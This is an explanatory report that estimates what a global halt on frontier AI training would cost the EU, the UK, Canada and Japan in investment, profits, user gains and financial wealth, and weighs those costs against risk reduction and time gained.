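# What the EU, the UK, Canada and Japan would lose and gain from a halt to frontier AI training

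## What is a frontier training halt, and which countries count as lagging middle powers?

A frontier training halt is an international agreement to stop training artificial intelligence (AI) models beyond a set size. It targets frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Only a few companies, called frontier developers, train them, and the best known (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google) are American. Supporters of a halt worry about AI systems that escape human control, engineered pandemics and mass unemployment. Most writing on the subject is about whether the United States and China could agree to a halt. Less of it covers Japan, Canada, the UK and the members of the European Union, which use AI widely but build little of the most advanced kind, and would have to accept whatever the two leaders signed.

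The most important distinction is between training a model and using it. In training, a developer runs an enormous computation over weeks or months to turn text and other data into a working model. Using the model is called inference, and each answer takes a far smaller computation. Both require computing power, or compute, which comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy website, compares training to writing a book and inference to printing copies. Training costs the same however many people use the model, while the total cost of inference grows with use. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, and projections in the essay reach several billion within a few years.

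Engineers measure a training run by counting its arithmetic operations. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) describes two legal thresholds that use this count. California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law, sets the threshold for a frontier model at 10²⁶ operations, a 1 followed by 26 zeros. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk above 10²⁵, a tenth as many. Germany's Jupiter supercomputer has 24,000 AI chips. If each chip manages about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and the machine sustains a third of that speed in training, a run of 10²⁶ operations would occupy all of Jupiter for nearly five months.

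### What a halt would stop, and what it would leave running

The standard design for a frontier training halt is a cap on training compute. Governments set a maximum number of operations for training a model, and existing models stay in use. Many writers call this a pause. Finke (2026) assumes this design in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* to study how such an agreement might end.

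A company that had already trained a model above the cap could go on selling it, and hospitals, banks and programmers would keep the tools they had when the halt was signed. The cap would probably not affect most of the world's AI compute, since Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, judged in May 2026 that most of it does not go to the frontier developers. Smaller developers would also carry on. Mistral AI in France and Cohere in Canada have trained their models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, according to the outside estimates that Schwab and colleagues use, so a cap at that level would not restrict either company until it wanted to train a model above it.

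Finke states that a compute limit will not pause AI development, even if it is set below what developers commonly use, because better training data and algorithms will keep improving the models. Better algorithms let a developer reach the same ability with fewer operations. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the number needed halves every year. Three years into a halt, a model trained at the cap would match one that needed eight times the cap on the day of signing. The actual rate is uncertain, partly because researchers find many improvements by running large experiments, which a cap might or might not restrict. Either way, a government that expects a halt to freeze the technology will overestimate what its users would lose and underestimate the leading companies' ability to pull ahead.

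A halt need not be permanent. Finke describes a cap that rises in steps, each with a condition, and recommends a fixed period during which a new organisation works out the conditions. A state could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances on four months' notice, because the quickest build of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. The circumstance Finke has in mind is that a country outside the agreement has bought enough chips to reach the cap. Finke assumes the signatories would be China and the members of NATO, which include the UK, Canada and most of the EU but not Japan. Finke expects signatories to press others to join, but a country that stayed out and built up to the cap would give signatories a reason to leave. That is an uncomfortable position for a country outside the treaty that hopes to catch up.

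Public debate sometimes treats other measures as a halt, but they would affect a country without a frontier developer quite differently. A slowdown, which was debated in 2026, deliberately reduces the pace of frontier development without stopping it, for instance by requiring a gap between model generations. A ban on releasing new models would still allow training. Developers would keep building better models and using them in-house while customers abroad stayed with the old ones, so a release ban could be worse for an importing country than a halt, and possibly worse than no agreement. A limit on chip production would restrict inference as well as training, make existing models more expensive to run, and reduce sales for the companies that make chips and chip-making machines, several of which are Dutch or Japanese.

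A government can also want rules for AI without wanting any of this. Limits are binding caps on what anyone may train. Oversight means testing, standards, incident reports and inspection, and it can exist with or without a cap. So far these countries have written rules for oversight, most of which are not legally binding. Schwab and colleagues reviewed the rules of twenty jurisdictions and found that only 22 percent of the relevant provisions were in binding law. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction in their sample legally requires companies to evaluate the models they build.

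### Which countries are middle powers?

International-relations scholars have long used "middle power" for states that have influence but are not great powers. They still disagree about whether to define the group by military strength, regional influence, conduct in international bodies or how states describe themselves. Writers on AI use the term more narrowly. Chatham House, a London policy institute, applies it to countries that cannot compete with the US and China in AI but still aim to influence how the technology develops and how governments regulate it.

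In an August 2026 study, Schwab and colleagues define a middle power as a country that hosts no frontier developer but is important in some other way, through its market, its regional influence or its rules. A country hosts a frontier developer if a company headquartered there had trained a general-purpose model at or above 10²⁶ operations by 30 July 2026. They rejected a wealth test because it would exclude Kenya and Nigeria, which are drafting some of the sample's most demanding duties for developers. Headquarters matter to them for legal reasons, because a state without a developer has to govern "models built elsewhere, by companies it cannot license or tax".

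To assess a halt, the definition of a middle power has to include wealth, because a rich country has AI income to lose and money to spend during any time a halt gives it. The useful definition is therefore an advanced economy, other than the US and China, that has influence over AI but does not lead in building it. The EU, the UK, Canada and Japan all fit, though the UK fits badly.

Google DeepMind, which builds Google's frontier Gemini models, has its head office in London, but its owner, Alphabet, is in California. Schwab and colleagues put the UK among their twenty, which makes sense only if DeepMind counts as American because of its parent. That classification is right as a guide to profits, because Gemini's earnings belong to Alphabet's shareholders, but it is a weaker guide to legal reach. British law applies to DeepMind's laboratory and staff, and a British government could in principle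 inspect or restrict the work there, whereas a French government could not do the same to OpenAI in San Francisco. A halt would also affect well-paid research jobs in London that a count of British-owned developers misses.

France has its own developer, Mistral, which is not quite at the frontier. A July 2026 opinion piece in Semafor described it as the only European firm anywhere near the frontier. France counts as a middle power because Mistral's estimated training compute falls below 10²⁶ operations. But that threshold is fixed while the frontier advances, so after one larger training run France could no longer count as a middle power, even if Mistral were no closer to the American leaders than before.

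South Korea passes the test easily, but the test leaves out income from frontier training, which can be large even for a country without a frontier developer. Two Korean companies, Samsung and SK Hynix, make most of the high-bandwidth memory used with AI processors. *Compute Forecast*, from Europe 2031, a scenario project on Europe's AI future, lists that memory among the bottlenecks in chip production. Japan and the Netherlands are in a similar position because they sell machines and materials to chipmakers.

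### How far behind they are

The table sets the four economies beside the US. Several cells hold a range or a bound, for reasons that matter to the argument.

| | Share of world AI compute | Private AI investment, 2025 | Leading domestic developer | Gap between its best model and the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Under 5% (September 2026) | $10.4–15.0 billion | Mistral AI (France) | More than about 7 months |
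| UK | Part of the 10–13% that all other countries share | $5.9 billion | Google DeepMind (US-owned) | None if Google's models count as British; otherwise more than about 7 months |
| Canada | Part of the same 10–13% | $4.3 billion | Cohere | More than about 7 months |
| Japan | Part of the same 10–13% | $1.1 billion | No clear leader; NTT, SoftBank and Preferred Networks have trained Japanese-language models | More than about 7 months |
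| US | 72% (chips acquired since 2022) | $285.9 billion | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google | Sets the frontier |

The EU's compute share comes from a September 2026 article by Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, as summarised by Feng Difan (2026) in *Less than 5%!* for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Europe 2031 gives roughly 5 percent for Europe as a whole. The American share comes from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which tracks chips through customs records and puts China at about 10 percent. Subtracting the US, Chinese and EU shares leaves about 13 percent for all other countries. Data in the Federal Reserve's *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom* (2026) imply just under 10 percent for the same group in July 2025, but the sample covers only 10 to 20 percent of world capacity. The group includes the Gulf states, India and South Korea, so the individual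 shares of the UK, Canada and Japan are probably small. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) describes the UK and Japan, once strong in traditional supercomputing, as marginal in AI supercomputing.

These shares measure where the chips are, not who controls them. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count, and some of it is outside the United States. Draghi complains that most of the data centres now under construction in Europe will serve American technology companies. European firms therefore control less than the EU's 5 percent share.

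The investment column uses Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which counts financing rounds such as venture capital. The report gives no figure for the EU, but the total lies between $10.4 billion, the sum for France, Germany, Belgium and Sweden, and $15.0 billion, the figure for Europe without the UK. Even at the top of that range, the EU, the UK, Canada and Japan together drew about 9 percent of the American total. The national figures leave out some spending that a halt would affect. Alphabet's spending on DeepMind is an internal budget, so it does not appear as British investment, and investment in American AI by Japan's SoftBank does not appear as Japanese.

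The last column is the weakest. Finke puts the US around seven months ahead of China, the next closest state, so Mistral, Cohere and the Japanese developers must be at least that far behind, and the true gap may be much longer. Other indicators also suggest a gap. Soumaya Keynes, in The Straits Times' *Where is Europe's AI boom?* (2026), counts one European model among the top 64 large language models. In an August 2026 chart by Dror Poleg, drawn from Epoch AI's database of notable models, the US and China account for nearly all the estimated compute used to train frontier models.

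### The argument from behind

One could use figures like these to argue that a worldwide halt would suit the countries in the first four rows. The argument has four premises, and the last is also its conclusion.

1. Low loss. A country that trains no frontier models gives up little when their training stops. The profits and most of the investment are elsewhere, and its firms and public services keep the models they already use.
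2. Useful time. While the leaders are held at the cap, the country can build what it lacks, including data centres, companies and skilled people.
3. A bad baseline. The baseline is what happens without a halt. The gap widens, access to the best models depends on decisions in Washington or Beijing, and the country absorbs the disruption from AI while others collect the gains.
4. Support for limits. Such countries therefore have good reason to back binding international limits on training, and their governments are the natural ones to do it.

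Strength in one premise can partly make up for weakness in another. If the baseline is grim enough, even a halt with large losses is worth having, and one with small losses may be worth having even if the country wastes the time. The step to the fourth premise is harder, because what would be good for a country may not be what its government will do, and because the country must now help bring about the halt instead of benefiting from one that others have arranged. The policy analyst Anton Leicht, whose work Schwab and colleagues discuss, accepts something close to the third premise but concludes that international instruments cannot bind the US government and that these states should focus on how AI is deployed at home.

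The first two premises are also in tension. A country that would lose nothing from a halt because it has so little AI industry is poorly placed to build one in a few years.

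## How do you work out what a halt would cost a country?

The cost of a halt is the gap between a country's income with the halt and its income in the baseline, added up over some number of years. Gross cost is the income the country loses. Net cost subtracts whatever the halt spares the country or allows it to do. Written out:

Gross cost = profits lost by residents + income lost from AI investment and exports of inputs − what those workers and resources earn in other uses + user gains that arrive later

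Net cost = gross cost − expected harm avoided − loss of relative position avoided − value of the time gained

Under fairly ordinary assumptions, most of what a country without a frontier developer would lose from a halt is the gains to its AI users. The claim that such a country has little to lose usually leaves these out because it is based only on profits and investment.

### What goes into gross cost

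Lost profits count as a loss to the countries where a company's owners live, and lost wages to the countries where its staff live. If a halt cuts Google DeepMind's earnings, Britain bears only the part that British residents own through Alphabet shares, and Canada bears a part if a Toronto pension fund holds the stock. Britain also loses if DeepMind's London researchers cannot find equally well-paid work. Statisticians similarly separate what a country produces (gross domestic product) from what its residents earn (gross national income).

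Cancelling a £1 billion data centre would cost Britain less than £1 billion, because much of the money would have gone on imported chips, and the builders, land and electricity have other uses. The loss is the difference between what they would have earned on the data centre and what they earn instead, including any earnings lost while they stand idle. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Financial Costs of an AI Pause* similarly argued that capital moves to its next-best use.

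That works less well for a factory that makes memory chips or chipmaking machines, since it cannot switch products quickly. Capital Economics, a forecasting firm, expected a fall in AI investment from any cause to slow US growth without a recession. Its economist Neil Shearing judged equipment suppliers such as Taiwan and Korea more likely to be hurt than the US, according to EconoTimes' *Capital Economics Says AI Pullback Could Slow U.S. Growth Without Recession*.

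The chips used for training can also be used for inference. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Gan (2026) estimates that at least 73 percent of one frontier developer's compute spending goes to things other than serving paying customers, so a halt could free a lot of capacity. It is uncertain how much of that capacity would serve users. Gan cites Anthropic's description of its compute as "a single, fungible pool", but also its warning that some leased or dedicated infrastructure could prove poorly suited to its needs. Any compute that does switch to inference would benefit a country that buys AI services, because it would make existing models cheaper to run.

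If a halt makes gains to users arrive later, how much users lose depends on how soon the delay starts and how long it lasts. They go without the better models that developers would have trained during the halt, and then without the successors of those models, until frontier models are as good as they would have been without the halt.

Adding the fall in share prices to lost profits counts the same loss twice. A share is a claim on a company's future profits, and its price is roughly what investors think those profits are worth today. If a halt wipes out profits worth $100 and the share falls by $100, the owner has lost $100, not $200. Either figure works, but the share price is easier to use when nobody can forecast the profits.

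Bayesian Investor's *Financial Costs of an AI Pause* (2026) models a two-year global pause beginning in 2028. Its summary lists $112 trillion of forgone AI revenue, $840 trillion of lost market value in the AI sector and an immediate $20 trillion fall in the S&P 500 index of large American companies. None of these figures measures lost national income. Revenue includes what companies spend on labour, power and chips, which have other uses. The $840 trillion is more than twenty times what the model takes the AI sectors to be worth before the pause, so nearly all of it is expected future growth. Part of the immediate fall is panic, since the model has companies outside AI losing 12 percent at once and recovering nearly all of it within a year. A crash can also reduce output if households spend less or lenders call in loans, and an estimate should count that lost output.

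### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers for two countries, a leader and a follower. The halt lasts two years, and the example counts its effects over ten years from the start, without discounting later years. Each year of frontier progress raises a country's annual output by 0.3 percent of GDP once its firms have adopted the new models, and these gains accumulate. The leader's firms take one year to adopt new models, and the country directly loses 3.0 percent of a year's GDP in profits, investment and exports, net of what the same resources would earn in other uses. The follower's firms take three years, and the country loses 0.3 percent of a year's GDP directly.

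The halt leaves the frontier two years behind the baseline, so output ends up 0.6 percent lower. The shortfall begins only when the missing models would have reached the economy. It grows over two years, averaging 0.15 percent in the first and 0.45 percent in the second, then stays at 0.6 percent for the rest of the ten years.

| Percent of one year's GDP | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| Direct loss | 3.0 | 0.3 |
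| User loss, two years of build-up | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| User loss, remaining years at 0.6 | 4.2 (seven years) | 3.0 (five years) |
| Total user loss | 4.8 | 3.6 |
| Gross cost | 7.8 | 3.9 |

In general, the user loss is *g* × *h* × (*T* − *L* − *h*/2), where *g* is the yearly gain from frontier progress, *h* is the length of the halt, *T* is the horizon and *L* is the adoption lag. The formula holds as long as the yearly loss finishes building up before the horizon ends.

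The direct losses differ tenfold, but the user losses are close and make up more than nine-tenths of the follower's gross cost. The remaining difference, 4.8 against 3.6, arises only because the count stops at year ten, which leaves out more of the follower's later losses. Over twenty years the figures would be 10.8 and 9.6.

The result depends heavily on the 0.3 percent. Financial News (2026) reported that the International Monetary Fund's range for AI's medium-term contribution to growth is 0.1 to 0.8 percentage points a year. The table shows the same calculation for both ends of that range, with direct losses unchanged, and adds two cases in which someone catches up.

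| Gross cost, percent of one year's GDP | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| Original case (0.3 percent a year) | 7.8 | 3.9 |
| 0.1 percent a year | 4.6 | 1.5 |
| 0.8 percent a year | 15.8 | 9.9 |
| Follower's adoption lag falls to one year by the end of the halt | 7.8 | 0.3 |
| Frontier makes up the lost two years within two years of restarting | 4.2 | 1.5 |

If the follower uses the halt to cut its lag from three years to one, the first models trained after the halt reach its economy in year three, the same year new models would have begun to arrive without a halt. Its user loss disappears, and it would gain a little from adopting the existing models sooner. But this counts as a benefit of the halt only if the halt made the faster adoption possible. If the government could have cut the lag anyway, the baseline should include the shorter lag too, and the user loss is then nearly as large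 as the leader's 4.8 percent.

The last row uses a mechanism from another of Gan's papers, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026). Compute keeps growing while a developer waits, so the developer restarts with more compute than it had and passes the later milestones faster. If that makes up the whole delay in two years, each country's user loss falls to 1.2 percent. An agreement that also stopped the growth of compute would remove most of this recovery.

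### From gross to net

The expected harm avoided is the size of the harm times how much the halt lowers its probability from the baseline. Jones's *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* gives a way to put a dollar value on the worst cases. American policymakers value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth about $100,000 a person, more than a year's US GDP per head.

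On that scale, the follower's gross cost of 3.9 percent of GDP is worth paying if the halt lowers each resident's risk of dying in an AI catastrophe by about 0.04 percentage points, or 1 in 2,600. If the government valued a life at a fifth of the American figure, relative to income, the break-even reduction would be around 1 in 500. People who think the danger is real and that a halt reduces it will find the gross cost small by comparison, while people who doubt either will put the benefit from lower risk close to zero. Better data on investment or productivity will not change many minds on those two questions.

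The term can also be negative. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) argue that if dangerous technology already exists, stagnation is not safe, because further progress may provide protection and richer societies will pay more for safety. They find that the growth rate that minimizes total risk is typically above zero and may be high.

The value of the time gained is the value of what a country builds during the halt that it could not have built otherwise. This includes domestic developers, data centres and trained staff, valued at what they add to later income minus the cost of developing them. The shorter adoption lag in the example is also a gain from the extra time, but the user loss already accounts for it, so including it here would count it twice.

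### Absolute and relative loss

A country can grow richer and still fall further behind the leader, so a halt could lower its income but improve its relative position. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the leader's income per head is 100 and the follower's is 80. Without a halt, they reach 150 and 100 after ten years. The follower is 25 percent better off, but it has gone from 80 percent of the leader's income to 67 percent. With a halt, they reach 125 and 95. The halt has cost the follower 5 but left it with 76 percent of the leader's income.

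Whether that matters depends on how the gap affects people. A much richer leading country can outbid others for engineers, chips and energy, spend more on its armed forces and set tougher terms for access to its models. Asterisk's *Beware the Permanent Periphery* argues that the 193 countries with no frontier developer to tax and regulate face the largest risks to their welfare and security, and that these risks may grow as the countries that make AI do better from it. An essay from Cambridge's Bennett School (2026) largely disagrees. It accepts that the leading companies are in something close to a zero-sum fight for market share, but calls it misleading to see nations as being in the same fight, since growth comes from technology that spreads.

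A lower rank in AI is a loss to a country only if it raises the prices residents pay, weakens their security or worsens their terms of access. The estimate should include only the part of that loss not already counted elsewhere.

In the worked example, a halt closes the gap only temporarily. The leader has adopted the last models trained before the halt by year one and gets nothing new until year three. By then the follower has adopted the same models, and the two are briefly level. The leader then starts to receive models trained since the restart, but the follower doesn't get them until year five, by which time the two-year gap has returned. The improvement lasts only if the follower's adoption lag shortens.

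### How recent models of delay count costs and benefits

Economists and philosophers have built several formal models of AI delay since pausing AI became a serious proposal. Most use the world or a single developer as the unit of analysis.

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan measures the cost of delay as the value of the services customers lose, counting both the compute that serves them and the quality of the model. One policy puts all compute into safety research for a year, then follows the original development path with all spare compute still going to safety. Customers get nothing for 30 months. They lose 100 percent of the value of services over two years but 13 percent over five, because compute grows so fast that most of the value comes in the later years. Among comparable policies, the smallest loss is 4.1 percent over five years, and that policy loses about half the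 value over two. Whether a policy looks minor or ruinous can therefore depend on the period chosen.

In Gan's scenario, the chance of losing control of AI is 75 percent at full speed and 8 percent under the stricter policy. Gan reports these risks beside the lost services without converting one into the other. Both probabilities come from assumptions, largely the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

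In that model, the benefit of a month's delay is *mA* − *w*, where *m* is the safety knowledge gained in the month, *A* is the future danger that this knowledge reduces, and *w* is the danger of running the current AI for another month. The benefit is largest at the start of an 18-month progression from AI that automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts. It turns negative after about 16 months, because by then the existing AI is dangerous and little danger remains ahead for the knowledge to reduce.

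*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* adds a cost that a simple account misses. When Gan slows capability research, customers wait longer both for better models and for development to finish and free its chips to serve them. A halt that releases training compute at once would reduce the loss of serving capacity, but not the delay in better models.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom measures the harm of delay in lives lost. About 170,000 people die each day, and AI far beyond human ability might prevent many of those deaths. If it raised remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400, launching it at once would give people more expected years of life than never launching it, provided the risk of it killing everyone was below 97 percent (1,400 × 0.03 is about 40). If safety research can reduce the risk, waiting makes sense, though usually for no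 more than a few years. People with less time left lose more by waiting, so by this reasoning a halt would do more harm to an old society such as Japan. Bostrom does not consider how gains might differ between the leading country's citizens and everyone else.

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a far more cautious conclusion than Bostrom. They find that a planner acting for all humanity would give up a great deal to avoid extinction, and might refuse to develop the technology at all if some risk remained. The result reverses only if welfare can rise without limit as people get richer. Much of the difference arises because Bostrom counts only people now alive, most of whom would die within decades anyway.

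In a race, a developer that pauses can also lose its lead. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models a race in which the leading developer gets a chosen distance ahead of safety research, then pauses until either safety research or its rival catches up. The model includes no direct cost of development and no users.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) comes closest to a country-level account. It models a leading and a following country. Each values survival at 1 and full strategic control at 4, and expects half the control if both race. The chance of catastrophe is 40 percent if both race and 10 percent if both pause. Racing costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. A joint pause is therefore worth 1.5 more to each country than a race, 0.9 from lower risk and 0.6 from lower development spending.

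Gan states that no evidence guides the choice of values for survival and control. The estimated risk reduction depends just as much on assumptions. In a separate simulation, a two-year joint pause leaves a 7 percent chance of catastrophe if the first country to finish ends the danger for everyone, but a 79 percent chance if the other country's programme continues and carries its own risks.

In that formula, a country outside the race would have no share of control and no development costs to save, so its gain from the pause would fall from 1.5 to 0.3, all of it from survival. The model has no separate entry for the better services the country's users would go without, so it cannot show whether 0.3 is enough to make up for that loss.

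No published estimate appears to give the cost of a halt country by country. Guthmann (2026), in the September forum post *How much "benefit" does a pause/pace cost us?*, asked how much benefit the world forgoes for each unit of time that frontier training stops, and had seen no great analysis even of that. Bayesian Investor's figures are for American shares and worldwide AI revenue. The nearest national estimates are for other policies. For example, Computer Weekly's *Strict sovereign AI policies could cost APAC economies billions* covers an Oxford Economics report for the AI Adoption Initiative, a group of AI policy experts, on what Asia-Pacific economies would lose by shutting out foreign AI providers. That policy would take away existing models, which a halt on training would leave in use.

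## What would these economies lose in investment, profits and wealth?

AI has become a large part of American growth. In the first half of 2025, private investment in categories close to AI was 9 percent of GDP and produced 40 percent of GDP growth, according to FXStreet's *United States* (2025). These categories include a lot of ordinary software and computers that companies would have bought anyway. Midgard Finance's *US Economy & the AI Boom*, a page on a little-known data site, attributes 1.3 percentage points of the 2.1 percent growth in the first quarter of 2026 to technology investment. The economist Marcello Estevao judged in *AI Can Lift Global Growth* (2026) that GDP would have been markedly weaker without AI.

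These figures overstate what the boom adds to American output, because GDP counts only what a country makes itself. Knightley, an economist at the bank ING, notes that US imports of technology goods tripled in two years to $60 billion a month. That raised annual imports by $480 billion over the two years, or about 0.8 percent of GDP per year. Subtracting this from the 1.3 points leaves a net contribution of around half a point. The calculation is rough, because the periods may not match and some of the imports have nothing to do with AI. But much of the spending clearly goes to chip and server makers in Asia, which buy Dutch and Japanese machines.

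The euro area's digital boom has been slower than America's and has consisted of different kinds of investment. In *From bricks to clicks*, a study for the European Central Bank (ECB), Andersson, Colombo and colleagues (2026) estimate that digital investment in the euro area grew by just over 60 percent between 2014 and 2025, while a similar American measure more than doubled. Most of the European money went on software, databases and research, and little went on building data centres. A cap on frontier training would hardly affect spending such as a German manufacturer's purchases of accounting software.

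No comparable series appears to exist for the UK, Canada or Japan. The only common measure is Stanford HAI's count of private AI financing, which the table below compares with approximate GDP.

| | Private AI investment, 2025 | GDP, 2025 | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| US | $285.9 billion | $30.6 trillion | 0.93% |
| Canada | $4.3 billion | $2.3 trillion | 0.19% |
| UK | $5.9 billion | $4.0 trillion | 0.15% |
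| EU | $10.4–15.0 billion | $21 trillion | 0.05–0.07% |
| Japan | $1.1 billion | $4.3 trillion | 0.03% |

The American share is five times Canada's and more than thirty times Japan's. Even if a halt ended every Canadian financing round and none of the money was put to another use, Canada would lose less than 0.2 percent of GDP a year in investment.

In a March 2026 speech on the Bank for International Settlements website, the ECB's chief economist Philip Lane argued that countries need not all invest to the same extent, because investment in the leading countries also raises productivity abroad. A small share of investment is therefore not necessarily a sign of failure. Users abroad do pay for the technology, and euro area payments to owners of intellectual property located in the US rose fivefold in a decade. Those payments would mostly continue under a halt, since companies would keep renting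 the same software and models.

The boom also reaches these economies through trade. Xinhua's *Global economic growth projected at 3.2 pct in 2026* (2026) reports the OECD's view that AI-related production and trade along international supply chains have supported world growth. In January 2026 the IMF found that technology investment was lifting North America and Asia more than other regions, but those regions include the US, Taiwan and South Korea, so we can infer little from this about Canada or Japan. The governor of the Bank of England, Andrew Bailey, said in November that AI investment was helping the British economy hold up better than expected, especially in business services, according to EconoTimes' *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability* (2026).

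### Data centres

If Draghi is right that most of the data centres under construction in Europe will serve American technology companies, those companies would also decide what happens to the projects after a halt. National figures on who pays for the data centres, or on how much of their work is training, do not seem to exist. However, a frontier training run needs tens of thousands of chips in closely linked clusters, and most of the capacity is in the US, where Semafor counts 25 gigawatts of AI compute, compared with a fraction of that in Europe. Most European, Canadian and Japanese data centres therefore probably run inference and ordinary cloud services, which a halt on training would not stop.

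A halt could reduce data centre investment in these economies. If American developers switched their training chips to inference, they would have spare capacity at home and less reason to build abroad. Some projects would survive because customers want fast responses or because the law requires data to stay in the country. Cheaper inference would also increase demand.

As an invented example, suppose a halt stopped £10 billion a year of British data-centre construction, of which £6 billion would have bought imported equipment. If builders and suppliers earned £3 billion of the remaining £4 billion on other projects, Britain would lose £1 billion a year, or about 0.03 percent of GDP.

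### Developers and laboratories

Mistral, the most valuable independent developer in these economies, was worth €21 billion in September 2026, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Mistral and DeepL CEOs push back on Europe quitting frontier AI*. That equals about 0.7 percent of France's annual GDP and 0.1 percent of the EU's, and foreign investors own part of the company.

A halt might not lower that value. The cap would hold back Mistral's American rivals first, but Mistral plans to increase its computing capacity sixfold over the next year and might soon reach the cap too. A developer whose largest run had used 2 × 10²⁵ operations would pass 10²⁶ if it used six times as much computing capacity for the same number of weeks. Investors who had paid for a chance to compete at the frontier would then own a company that could not train beyond the cap, though no other company could either.

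The other companies are smaller. In funding rounds in the second half of 2025, investors valued Cohere at about $7 billion, the German image-model company Black Forest Labs at about $3.3 billion and Tokyo's Sakana AI at about $2.6 billion. Cohere's recurring revenue was roughly $240 million a year at the end of 2025, or 0.01 percent of Canadian GDP. A cap at 10²⁶ operations would barely restrict Black Forest Labs, because image models need far less compute than frontier language models, or Sakana, which is known for methods that combine existing models.

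Britain's main loss at Google DeepMind would be the London staff's pay. As an illustration, if 3,000 people each earned £150,000 a year less, the total would be £450 million a year, or 0.015 percent of GDP. Many would keep their jobs. AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, took a tiny fraction of the compute of a frontier language model, and similar work could continue. Some of those who left might join British start-ups or universities, which now struggle to match DeepMind's pay.

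### Chip equipment

The largest production losses would probably fall on companies that equip chip factories. ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, and Japan has Tokyo Electron, Advantest and several leading suppliers of wafers and chemicals. ASML's sales in 2025 were €32.7 billion, equal to nearly 3 percent of Dutch GDP. The share that comes from AI is uncertain because a chipmaker can use the same machine to make processors for AI servers, phones and cars.

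A halt could cut orders for chipmaking machines by a much larger percentage than it cut demand for chips. A chipmaker with 100 machines might replace 5 a year and add 20 to expand. If weaker demand led it to add only 10, its orders would fall from 25 to 15, or 40 percent, even though its output was still growing. If half of ASML's sales depended on AI and that half fell by 40 percent, the company would lose about €6.5 billion in sales a year. Perhaps half of that would have paid for foreign parts, or for staff and materials that could be used elsewhere, which leaves a loss of nearly 0.3 percent of Dutch GDP. The same fall would cost Japan a smaller share of its GDP because its suppliers are a smaller part of its economy.

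### Shares in American technology companies

Euro area households hold about €440 billion of shares in the American technology companies known as the Magnificent Seven (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Tesla), mostly through investment funds, according to *The AI boom*, a post on the ECB's blog (Andersson, Breckenfelder and colleagues, 2026). Many of these households may not realise how concentrated their savings are, according to the post. Insurers and pension funds have about the same exposure (Cyprus Mail, 2026). Together, these holdings are worth roughly €880 billion, which is 5.6 percent of the euro area's annual GDP and more than forty times Mistral's value.

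Much of this wealth is recent. Euro area investors' holdings of all American shares quadrupled between 2015 and 2025, and rising prices accounted for about 70 percent of the increase (Baudino, Bosio and colleagues, 2026, *Drivers of investor behaviour in highly valued equity markets*).

Among these companies, chipmakers and power suppliers would probably lose more from a halt than companies that sell AI services, which would also save the cost of training. The Bank of England's *All chips in!* (2025), a staff analysis, traces the spending on AI infrastructure to the expectations that huge numbers of people and firms will use AI and that developers will need enormous compute to build more powerful models. A halt would contradict the second expectation but leave the first largely in place. Many suppliers' shares fell for a similar reason in January 2025, when the Chinese developer DeepSeek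 released a reasoning model that cast doubt on how much compute AI needed.

Central banks have studied how a fall in AI shares could threaten financial stability, but not a fall caused by a halt. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) says current valuations depend on very ambitious earnings expectations. It finds that euro area banks have no material exposure to a correction, but that some investment funds and other non-banks are more vulnerable and could pass losses on to the banks. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) calls the British financial system resilient, but warns that the complex and opaque financing of AI makes stress more likely to spread.

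A recent fall in share prices gives some support to both halves of that judgment. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports that companies on the Nasdaq exchange lost more than $4 trillion of market value in one week of November 2026, before prices partly recovered, and that the effect on other markets was limited. That loss is only a fifth of the immediate fall that Bayesian Investor's model predicts for a two-year pause. The large cloud companies have more than $4 trillion of debts and other commitments, by the Bank of England's estimate, and these could become harder to meet if investors expected less revenue from AI.

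### What Norway's fund has modelled

Norway is outside the four economies, but its sovereign wealth fund has published the most detailed stress test. Norges Bank Investment Management's *Stress testing* applies an "AI correction" to the fund's holdings at the end of 2025. In the scenario, spending on AI fails to raise productivity, investors expect lower profits and demand a higher return for holding shares, and the losses spread to other markets. Shares fall by 53 percent, bonds gain 10 percent because central banks cut interest rates, and the fund as a whole loses 35 percent, or 7,439 billion kroner.

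Without the 582 billion kroner gain on bonds, the loss would be closer to 38 percent. Andersson, Breckenfelder and colleagues doubt that governments and central banks could cushion a crash as they did after the dot-com bubble, because they now have less room to act.

The fund's losses would quickly reach the public budget. Its chief executive, Nicolai Tangen, said in *The Finance Speech* (2026) that it pays for a quarter of Norway's national budget, under a rule that limits withdrawals to 3 percent of its value a year. Under that rule, a loss of 7,439 billion kroner would cut the yearly limit by about 220 billion, compared with the 579 billion in this year's budget. In a worse case, which Tangen based on the Great Depression, the fund's shares lose 80 percent of their value and the limit falls to around 290 billion.

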